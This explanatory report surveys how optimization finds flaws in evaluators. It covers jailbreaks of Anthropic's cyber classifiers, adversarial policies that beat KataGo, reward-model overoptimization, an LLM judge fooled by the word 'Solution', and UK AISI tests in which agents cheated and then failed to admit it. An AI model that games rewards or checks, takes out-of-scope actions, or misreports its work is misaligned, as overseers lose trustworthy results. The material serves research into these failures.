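In June 2026, three days after Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5, the US government issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers (CADE, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, 2026). According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic indicated that the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, including finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

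New Kerala's *Anthropic Says US Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and "non-universal" and said that other models offered the same capability. Anthropic also warned that the same standard could stop every new release by leading developers. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the UK institute's record supports the warning. The institute found jailbreaks in every system it tested, so all of them could have been suspended if one jailbreak were enough.

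The harm from this bypass is hard to judge. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, when the model's classifiers detect a forbidden cyber task, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. An attacker who bypasses the classifiers therefore gains only the difference in skill between the two models. Security teams also routinely look for vulnerabilities in order to fix them, so the same request may come from an attacker or a programmer checking their own code.

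After restoring access, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers are and are not meant to block, and a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. In July, Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that users may now ask the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, according to the company's *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), reports that the classifiers were triggered on 42% of one benchmark with Fable 5 and on 5% with Opus 5, while measures of robustness hardly changed. An answer that counted as a safeguard failure in June could therefore be permitted a few weeks later.

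### Existence and cost

One reading of this evidence is that a failure always exists, so the worst-case argument stands. The relevant measure is then whether anyone ever succeeded. The UK institute has succeeded every time, experts broke the two-stage classifiers after a bounty had failed to, and the human contestants in Nasr and colleagues' study broke every defence in the subset they attacked. On this reading, the hours and money an attack takes reflect only the current skill of attackers. Davies and colleagues spent $330 on queries against Anthropic's classifiers, compared with FAR.AI's $14,000. The models were different, but the gap is a reason to expect that a better searcher would pay much less.

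On the other reading, a safeguard works if attackers give up or get caught before they succeed. The relevant measurements are expert hours, cost per jailbreak, attempts per success and the share of ordinary users turned away. Most of these have improved, at least for the best-defended models and subjects. Detection may matter more than any of them, and companies rely on it. Anthropic lists offline monitoring, access controls and rapid response among its defences in a risk report, and OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse more requests from accounts flagged as high-risk.

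But hardly anyone has measured how well detection works. Anthropic took no action against persistent attackers in its demonstration, and Davies and colleagues used accounts that were exempt from bans. These tests therefore can't show how often an ordinary attacker would lose an account before finding a jailbreak, or how easily the attacker could open another. A useful test would give attackers ordinary accounts, leave bans on and count how many attackers still found a jailbreak.

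I think the two readings are easier to reconcile than they first appear.

The successful breaks support the premises that evaluators make errors and that search finds them. The cost figures count against the conclusion that a low failure rate gives no protection, at least while attackers can reach a model only through a company's servers.

Selection bias can make deployed models look either more or less secure than they are. People announce the jailbreaks they find, but most reports omit the number of failed attempts. The UK institute's researchers chose the two systems in their comparison of 10 minutes with seven hours, and they acknowledge that progress can look rapid or slight depending on which systems are compared. Companies decide which of their own tests to publish and where to set the threshold for success. The most valuable jailbreaks may never be published, since someone who can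 use or sell one has little reason to hand it over for $15,000. Contests that log attempts record the failures too, but they can't include attackers who don't take part.

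## Trained opponents against superhuman Go programs

Most of the classifiers and language models in these attacks were worse than people at some part of their task, so greater capability might remove their failures. Go is a good test of this because Go programs have been far stronger than any person for years. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board.

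KataGo, the strongest public Go program when researchers attacked it, should be unusually hard to break. It learns through self-play, playing millions of games against itself to train its neural network to predict good moves and the winner. As the program improves, so does its opponent, much as adversarial training exposes a classifier to new attacks. Researchers have proved that idealized forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

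KataGo also searches ahead during play. It explores possible continuations one position at a time (each step is a "visit") and uses the network to judge them, so it can correct some of the network's mistakes before it moves. With unlimited search, it would never make a mistake. Its opponent also has few options, since a player can only place one stone or pass each turn.

### Training an opponent

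An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to make a particular opponent play badly. *Adversarial Policies* (2019), by Adam Gleave and colleagues, demonstrated such policies in contests between simulated robots, including a penalty shootout and a bout between two humanoids in a round arena. The victims had trained against old versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. The attacker could affect what a victim observed only by moving. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found the same weakness in simpler settings where the victim received a short, complete description of the situation, so faulty perception of complicated inputs can't be the whole explanation.

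Those robots were below human level, however. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo. They could run its network on any position and see the output, but they couldn't see the weights or compute gradients. They call this gray-box access. Their training method was close to KataGo's own, with four changes:

1. The adversary started from random weights, in a much smaller network than KataGo's.
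2. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side's moves.
3. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. It faced weak early versions of KataGo first. Once it won often enough, it moved on to a later version or one that searched more.

The first adversary took 20.4 GPU-days to train (days of computing on one V100 graphics chip) and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass while behind on points, then passed too, which ended the game. The researchers scored the games under the computer rules that KataGo had trained on and switched off its features for human-style play, so the result was more than a scoring dispute, even though human players would probably have agreed that some of the adversary's stones were lost. A hard-coded rule against passing too early stopped the attack completely.

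Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against KataGo with this rule in place. It also beat KataGo without the rule, winning 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move. They estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. Training the adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, just under 14% of their lower-bound estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later put the share at 10%.

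The adversary is bad at Go. It played over 2,300 games on a public server and ranked as a novice, and a novice on the research team beat it. KataGo beats professionals, so the adversary must be defeating it by exploiting a specific weakness.

### The cyclic attack

The adversary begins with a small group of stones that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with a closed loop of its own stones. Over a hundred or more moves, the adversary surrounds the loop from outside and captures it. KataGo's network usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. A person with a few months of practice might well see the danger in time.

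David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network passes information along a group from stone to stone and has no way to detect when that information has gone round a loop. It would then count the same empty points several times and rate the group as very safe. Such loops are very rare in normal games, so a wrong rule for them barely lowers KataGo's average performance.

Giving KataGo more search lowers the adversary's win rate, but slowly. The adversary still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The search relies on the same network to judge positions, so it may not reveal the danger until it gets close to the capture. The adversary also learned to set deeper traps during training. In games it won against KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves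 after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 when KataGo used much less search.

Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five. But they had selected positions where a lot of search had already failed. KataGo needed no more than 500,000 visits to find a winning move in eight of ten positions that it had misplayed at 1,600.

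Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. With no further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. Timbers and colleagues, working independently with a similar method, beat a replica of DeepMind's AlphaZero in 65% of games at 800 visits.

People did better than the adversary at attacking other programs. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned the strategy from game records and used it without a computer's help. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023), from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, describes him as an amateur player. He won 14 of 15 games against the top bot on the server, a version of KataGo, and won again after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would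 almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs. They can exploit the flaw without the large computation and access to KataGo's network that were needed to find it.

### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such loops. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo with search. But the defence had not removed the flaw. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it then won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. They roughly estimate from the training curve that a win rate above 90% would take about 10,000 GPU-days, over four times the compute used for the original attack.

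Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. The table shows the attacker's compute, including the training of any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the defended program's.

| Defended program | Earlier attacks | Newly trained attackers | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Original adversary won no games | Cyclic attack won 65% at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
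| | | "Gift" attack won 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic attack above fell to 3%, gift attack to 0% | New cyclic attack won 75% at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Earlier rounds' adversaries won a few percent | Ninth adversary won 59% at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| | | Separately trained adversary won 81% at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
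| Program with a vision transformer | Original adversary won 2.5% at 512 visits | New cyclic attack won 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

In the new gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from recapturing. This revives a group of the adversary's stones that had been dead. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added examples of this attack and the latest cyclic attack to its training, which almost eliminated both. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older adversary for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of what KataGo's training had used by then. The adversary then won most of its games with a bigger loop.

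The second defence alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to win over 95% of games at 256 visits against each adversary it trained on. But small variations in the loop or the stones inside it could beat KataGo again, although people find all of them about equally easy to handle. The defence also weakened KataGo. At 4,096 visits, the final version lost 66% of its games against the version it started from.

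The third defence tested whether the network's design caused the vulnerability. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs use convolutional networks, which process the board in small neighbourhoods, a design that would fit Wu's explanation. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It won two of three games against professionals, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates it "just shy of superhuman". The cyclic attack still worked. Because the program had trained for only 563 GPU-days, its defeat is little evidence of how hard a stronger program would be to attack, but it shows that convolution isn't the only cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause.

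In these results, the attacker's advantage is smaller than the compute shares suggest. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defences, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. A developer who sees each new attack and can retrain quickly could therefore force attackers to use far more compute. But these adversaries were trained against a private copy of the program, where the developer could not see the attacks.

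Other training methods may do better than plain self-play. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of strategies, or using the approach behind DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego. *GARIP* (2026) compares methods like DeepNash's in small games. Each method keeps the program's strategy close to a reference strategy during self-play. The study then freezes the trained program and trains a new opponent against it. In one game, programs whose reference was updated during training were far harder to exploit than those with a fixed reference or none. The study also tests Connect Four, Othello, Hex and a small form of shogi, but a method that works in such games may not work in Go.

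### What self-play missed

KataGo had played about 56.6 million self-play games before the attack and still had the flaw. The adversary learned to exploit it in about a million games. This is strong evidence that search can find failures that remain despite very high average-case ability, even in a system that trains by competing.

The same numbers are evidence against assuming that a system's own optimization will find whatever flaws exist. KataGo trained by playing against itself and was rewarded for winning, so its opponent had the blind spot in every game. A strategy that people can learn from game records would have beaten that opponent, but self-play never taught KataGo to use it.

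Self-play did give KataGo an incentive to find this attack, because capturing the loop would have won the game. But setting up the attack requires moves that look terrible for most of the game, and KataGo chose its moves using the same network that misjudged these positions. It was therefore unlikely to try the attack, and it couldn't learn that the attack worked without trying it. Tseng and colleagues similarly suspect that playing against an opponent with identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration.

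The reply therefore seems right that the missing element was a search directed at KataGo's weaknesses. The adversary had a smaller network and a similar learning method, but it trained against a fixed opponent whose replies it could predict. Wang and colleagues also started one adversary from an early version of KataGo and trained it against the version that couldn't pass early. This adversary found a flaw created by the rule against early passing. It set up positions where any move would cost the program its own stones and only passing was safe. KataGo's own network could thus learn to exploit a version of KataGo once it was trained to do so.

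An AI system that trains against a separate reward model resembles the adversary more than it does KataGo, because the reward model may stay fixed for long periods while training pushes the system towards whatever the reward model scores too highly. FAR.AI, which employed several of these researchers, has raised a similar concern about AI systems that learn from exploitable helper models.

While training the gift adversary, Tseng and colleagues stopped games at a limit of 900 moves and decided the winner from the board as it stood. The adversary learned to drag out many games to the limit, and the researchers worried that it could win this way from positions it would have lost if play had continued. When they counted games that reached the limit as losses for the adversary, the share of such games fell from 59% to 22%. It fell to zero only after they penalized stalling more heavily than the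 worst possible defeat.

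## Experiments in which a system's own optimization meets a flawed evaluator

The Go adversary learned to exploit the 900-move limit without being told to, because its reward depended on that rule and training pushed it towards whatever the rule scored too highly. The researchers noticed because anyone can look at a board and see that the game isn't over. Similar exploits are harder to notice in language models, because developers use reward models to avoid asking people to judge every answer.

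Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around the cost of human judgement by replacing the people too. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they call the gold model, played the part of the human judges, and its score counted as the true value. The experiment had four steps:

1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
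2. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. These are the proxies.
3. They optimized a language model, called the policy, against one proxy at a time. The gold model had no influence on this step.
4. They scored the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

They optimized either by best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, or by reinforcement learning, with the proxy's scores as rewards.

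### How far the policy has moved

Gao and colleagues measured optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized policy π and the initial policy π₀. The divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y sampled from π. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n alone. Let u be the share of the initial policy's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, u has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and averaging log(nuⁿ⁻¹) over that density gives

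KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000, this is 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats. For n = 60,000, it is about 10.0 nats, so sixty times as many samples add only about four nats.

### Two curves

The fitted curves use the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL, and set the initial policy's average gold score to zero. The gold score R is then

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

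The coefficients α and β are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how fast the gains shrink as optimization continues.

The proxy score keeps rising, roughly in proportion to d. The gold score rises at first, then peaks and falls. For best-of-n, it peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

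In the reinforcement learning runs, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the curve still holds that far into training, a developer who trained 2.7 times as long as was best would get a model no better than the original, even though its proxy score would be higher than at any earlier step.

Over-optimization does less harm with best-of-n. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 samples per prompt and is still 1.16 with 60,000. The whole gain would disappear only at about 200 billion samples.

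Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. Its predictions held, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

### Better evaluators and larger policies

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size of proxy, while β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, but above that, more comparisons helped. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold score, whereas training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

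Weak evidence also suggested that proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons held up equally well under optimization, regardless of their size and training data. If so, an average-case measurement can provide some information about how an evaluator will perform under search. In the experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, by contrast, the miss rate on ordinary text stayed the same while the effort needed to find a failure doubled.

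Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is surprising because one would expect a more capable policy to exploit a given proxy faster. It counts somewhat against the idea that capability by itself makes overoptimization worse, though the comparison covers only two models, both very small by current standards.

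The gold model is also flawed. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the answer that scored highest under a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it was a sentence about potholes, which got a gold score of 0.55, higher than the right answer's. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the difference between what a judge rewards and what people want, so the total loss in practice could be larger.

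### Why the true value falls

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how a rare error can become dominant. A model gives one of three answers, with probabilities 49%, 49% and 2% and true qualities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score. If the spurious score is 1 for the rare, bad answer and 0 for the other two, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

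The reward looks informative on ordinary output because it ranks the two common answers correctly. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty λ multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a smaller λ means stronger optimization.

| Drift penalty λ | Share of the bad answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
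| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild optimization mostly moves probability from the mediocre answer to the good one. As optimization gets stronger, probability moves to the overrated answer because it has the highest reward, even though nothing in the procedure targets errors.

Gao and colleagues explain their curves similarly. They attribute part of the gap between the scores to ordinary noise, as in the optimizer's curse, and the fall mainly to answers unlike the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. In other experiments, they had seen optimized policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

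*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how systems raise a reward by exploiting its flaws, argues that strong optimization "systematically forces" a policy towards whatever the evaluator fails to measure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) disagrees that the true value must follow one kind of curve when an imperfect proxy is optimized. If a proxy overrates every answer by the same amount, it still ranks them perfectly, so optimization does no harm. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in which the true value can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

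The second view seems right. The effect of the errors depends on which answers they favour, and the three-answer example would show steady improvement if the best answer had the spurious score. But developers seldom know in advance which answers their evaluator overrates.

### Later versions of the experiment

Some newer training methods have no separate reward model and instead adjust the policy directly so that it gives preferred answers more often than rejected ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall even with these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true value. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the overall shape. Correcting for answer length did not prevent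 the decline and may have made it worse, so a known bias towards length can't fully explain it.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak depends on the amount of data, a question Gao and colleagues had left open. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

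In these experiments, the peak gain grew with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this relationship explained 99.2% of the variation between datasets, while growth in proportion to M explained 57.1%. Growth with log M explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy can't distinguish it from √log M. For the larger proxies, statistical tests favoured √log M.

Either way, the returns grow very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%, and doubling its value at 600 would take 600⁴ comparisons, or about 130 billion.

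Aouad and colleagues also derived the pattern from a simple model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. If p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt and K is the KL divergence allowed, no policy can gain more than

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first term limits how much any policy can gain by moving a distance K, even with perfect information. The second limits how much can be learned from M comparisons. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further optimization can't raise the bound, so the limit on K should grow with the logarithm of the dataset's size. Since the KL divergence for best-of-n is about log n − 1, the number of samples worth drawing could grow as fast as the dataset. The strategy they construct to approach the bound draws fewer samples, with the number growing only as √M.

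In this model, true reward can level off but can't fall, at least with the proxy that Aouad and colleagues use in their proof. That proxy scores each answer by its expected true reward given all the comparisons, so an answer the comparisons provide no information about gets an average score. A policy that maximizes this proxy earns, on average, a true reward equal to its proxy score. A falling curve is therefore a sign that the proxy differs from the one in the proof, for instance by giving high scores to unfamiliar answers without good evidence.

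Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of existing answers that imitates reinforcement learning. They did not train a policy, so their results don't show whether training would find worse exploits than selection does.

### Designs and plans

Engineers face the same problem when they optimize a physical design against a learned score. They train a network on past designs to predict measured results, then adjust a new design to raise the prediction. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) tested this on seven tasks, including the design of superconductors, DNA sequences and simulated robot bodies. The search followed the network's gradient with respect to the design, just as an attacker follows the gradient with respect to a picture.

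The worst result was for a four-legged robot. The network had learned from data on 25,009 robots, the best of which scored 0.565. The search proposed 128 new designs, and the best of them averaged 0.293 over eight trials, much worse than simply copying the best robot in the data.

But on five of the seven tasks, the same unprotected search beat the best design in the data. For DNA sequences that bind to certain proteins, it scored 0.977, while the best known sequence scored 0.439. Trabucco and colleagues call the similarity to adversarial examples superficial. These successes show that changing a design can improve its actual performance, so a higher prediction may be correct, whereas an attack on a picture leaves the right answer unchanged.

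A learned world model, which predicts what will happen after each action, creates a similar risk for planning. A planner tests sequences of actions in the model and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot can walk through a wall, a thorough planner will choose that route over the longer one around the wall. A less thorough planner might never test the route through the wall.

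Several practical shortcomings led Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) to conclude, in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, that learned models may be a poor match for standard planning programs. Their alternative, Diffuser, has no separate planner. A network generates a whole sequence of states and actions by gradually removing noise from a random one, so planning is nearly the same as sampling from the model. This should keep plans closer to behaviour the model has seen, for much the same reason that limiting a language model's drift keeps its answers familiar.

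### A judge that accepted "Solution"

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most complete failure, which happened by accident during the training of a policy to solve reasoning problems. A larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer and replied YES, for a reward of 1, or NO, for a reward of 0.

During one run, the policy stopped solving problems. Its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and many were just the opening of a solution, such as "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge kept answering YES, even though it was given the reference answer and the responses contained no answer.

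Zhao and colleagues then gave ten such strings, including a single space and a colon, to a range of judges on five sets of problems. They also measured how well many of the judges agreed with people on 500 ordinary responses, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case |
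|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with added empty responses | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current models, but the comparison between columns is useful. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o agreed with people about equally well on ordinary responses, yet one accepted empty responses more than four times as often as the other. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with people would not have learned of this difference.

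The reward explains why the policy stopped solving problems. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the single word "Solution" for 69% to 91% of problems, depending on the set. A policy that solved a smaller share than that would earn more reward by writing "Solution" every time. The exploit was also easy to find, because real solutions often begin with phrases like this and the policy only had to stop early.

Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Making the judge reason step by step and vote over five attempts lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Larger judges in the Qwen family were not consistently safer. Hiding the question from the judge cut the 72-billion-parameter model's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning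 problems.

### What countermeasures achieve

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues retrained the judge. They took 20,000 problems, kept only the first sentence of a model's solution to each, labelled these fragments NO and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. This lowered the average acceptance rate to 0.1% without much reducing the judge's agreement with people. Most of the improvement over the original 7-billion-parameter model came from the ordinary examples, which alone lowered the rate from 12.6% to 1.1%.

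None of the ten test strings was in the added data, so the judge learned something more general than a list of strings. But a fixed set of strings is an easy test. KataGo's developers also nearly eliminated a known attack, and then further training of the attacker found a variant that worked. Training a new policy against the repaired judge would be a better test, because that training could find errors the judge still makes.

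Developers using reinforcement learning usually penalize the policy for drifting from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty acted like early stopping. It kept the policy from moving as far, but it didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A limit on KL divergence also has to be set near the point where the gold score peaks, which developers can't locate without a gold model. A limit chosen for one method doesn't carry over to another, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

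Measuring drift is still useful. In the run Zhao and colleagues describe, the KL divergence surged as the answers collapsed, so anyone watching either the divergence or the answers' length could have stopped the run.

An ensemble is a group of separately trained evaluators. They are meant to make different mistakes, so an option that exploits one of them should get lower ratings from the rest. A conservative evaluator is instead trained to give lower ratings to the options that a search would find. Trabucco and colleagues start from designs in the data and follow the evaluator's gradient for 50 steps to find designs that it rates highly. They then train it to lower those ratings while keeping its ratings of real designs up. This is close to adversarial training, except that nobody measures the new designs. The method relies on the assumption that high ratings far from the data are too high.

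| Method | Normalized average over seven tasks | Best of 128 designs for the four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.750 | 0.293 |
| Ensemble, using the lowest prediction | 0.829 | 0.479 |
| Ensemble, using the average prediction | 0.852 | 0.445 |
| Conservative network | 0.985 | above 0.565 |

Ensembles recovered part of the loss on the robot task but still did worse than the best robot in the data. This suggests that the networks made many of the same mistakes, as expected if they were all trained on the same 25,009 robots. The conservative method was the only one tested that beat the best known design on every task. On the DNA-binding task, however, it reached only 0.945, compared with 0.977 for the ordinary network, because giving unfamiliar designs lower scores also rules out some good ones. Trabucco and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that the network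 doesn't on average overrate the designs that a search of the same length would find. A longer or different search could find designs that this guarantee doesn't cover.

Fresh feedback deals with the cause more directly. The developer stops from time to time, collects new judgements on the answers that the policy now gives, and retrains the reward model. Gao and colleagues did not test this, but their formula predicts the benefit. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, and α and β stay the same in each round, the gold score becomes

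R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The extra βd log k can be large. At the distance where a single round would peak, its gain is exactly βd, so three rounds would slightly more than double it. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that judges remain as reliable on the new answers as on the old ones. It also can't hold for very many rounds, because the formula fails at small distances.

All of these methods improve the score that training optimizes. Adding a monitor's verdicts to that score is riskier than it looks, because training against a monitor can produce misbehaviour that the monitor does not detect.

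### Compared with the collapse under attack

Gradient attacks made an ordinary image classifier get nearly every image it had classified correctly wrong, using changes that people could hardly see. In most of the experiments without an attacker, however, optimization improved results at first. The proxies that Gao and colleagues trained were useful guides until true performance peaked. In these cases, a flawed evaluator gives some protection under search, but only up to a limited amount of optimization, and better data raise that limit slowly.

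The severity of the failure seems to depend more on whether the search can easily reach bad options with top scores than on whether it has access to the evaluator's gradient. Trabucco and colleagues' search had the gradient and still improved most designs, while the reasoning policy in Zhao and colleagues' experiment received only YES or NO and ended up producing nothing useful. That policy could reach the worst possible response just by stopping early.

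The smooth curves average over many prompts, so they may also understate the problem. On the sponge riddle, the answer went from correct to nonsense between 10 and 100 samples, and Gao and colleagues note that individual questions don't follow the smooth trend. The average may be what matters for a chatbot, but where one bad output could do irreversible harm, a developer would need to know how bad the worst optimized outputs are, which a rising average gold score doesn't show.

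In all of these experiments, the search only optimized the score. Gao and colleagues distinguish this from a policy that actively manipulates its evaluator, which they thought their models were too weak to do. They caution that their curves may not hold for systems that can.

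## AI agents that exploited flaws in their tasks

The policies that Gao and colleagues trained could only write an answer and receive a score. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps by running code, reading files and sometimes browsing the web, so it can also act on the program that scores it. In 2026, testers repeatedly caught agents doing this without being told to.

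The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for this behaviour in its tests of hacking ability. In each test, the agent has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system, and rules limit what it may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach the goal by a route the task was not meant to allow. The label doesn't imply an intent to deceive. Another language model, the monitor, read the records of the runs and marked attempts to cheat.

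All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The GPT-5.4 figure is 67 of 475 runs, so chance alone could move it by about three percentage points either way, and the order of the three OpenAI models probably means little. Common tactics were looking up solutions online, attacking systems outside the test's scope and probing the test software for the answer. The rates count attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and AISI calls them lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some. AISI's staff read the records of its published tests by hand and believe no undetected cheating has inflated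 the results.

AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. Five models from two developers are too few to settle this. The worst-case argument also implies that a stronger optimizer will find flaws that a weaker one misses, which a count of cheating attempts doesn't test.

Asking the agents afterwards did not reliably detect cheating, because they didn't consistently admit to it. They described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40%. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

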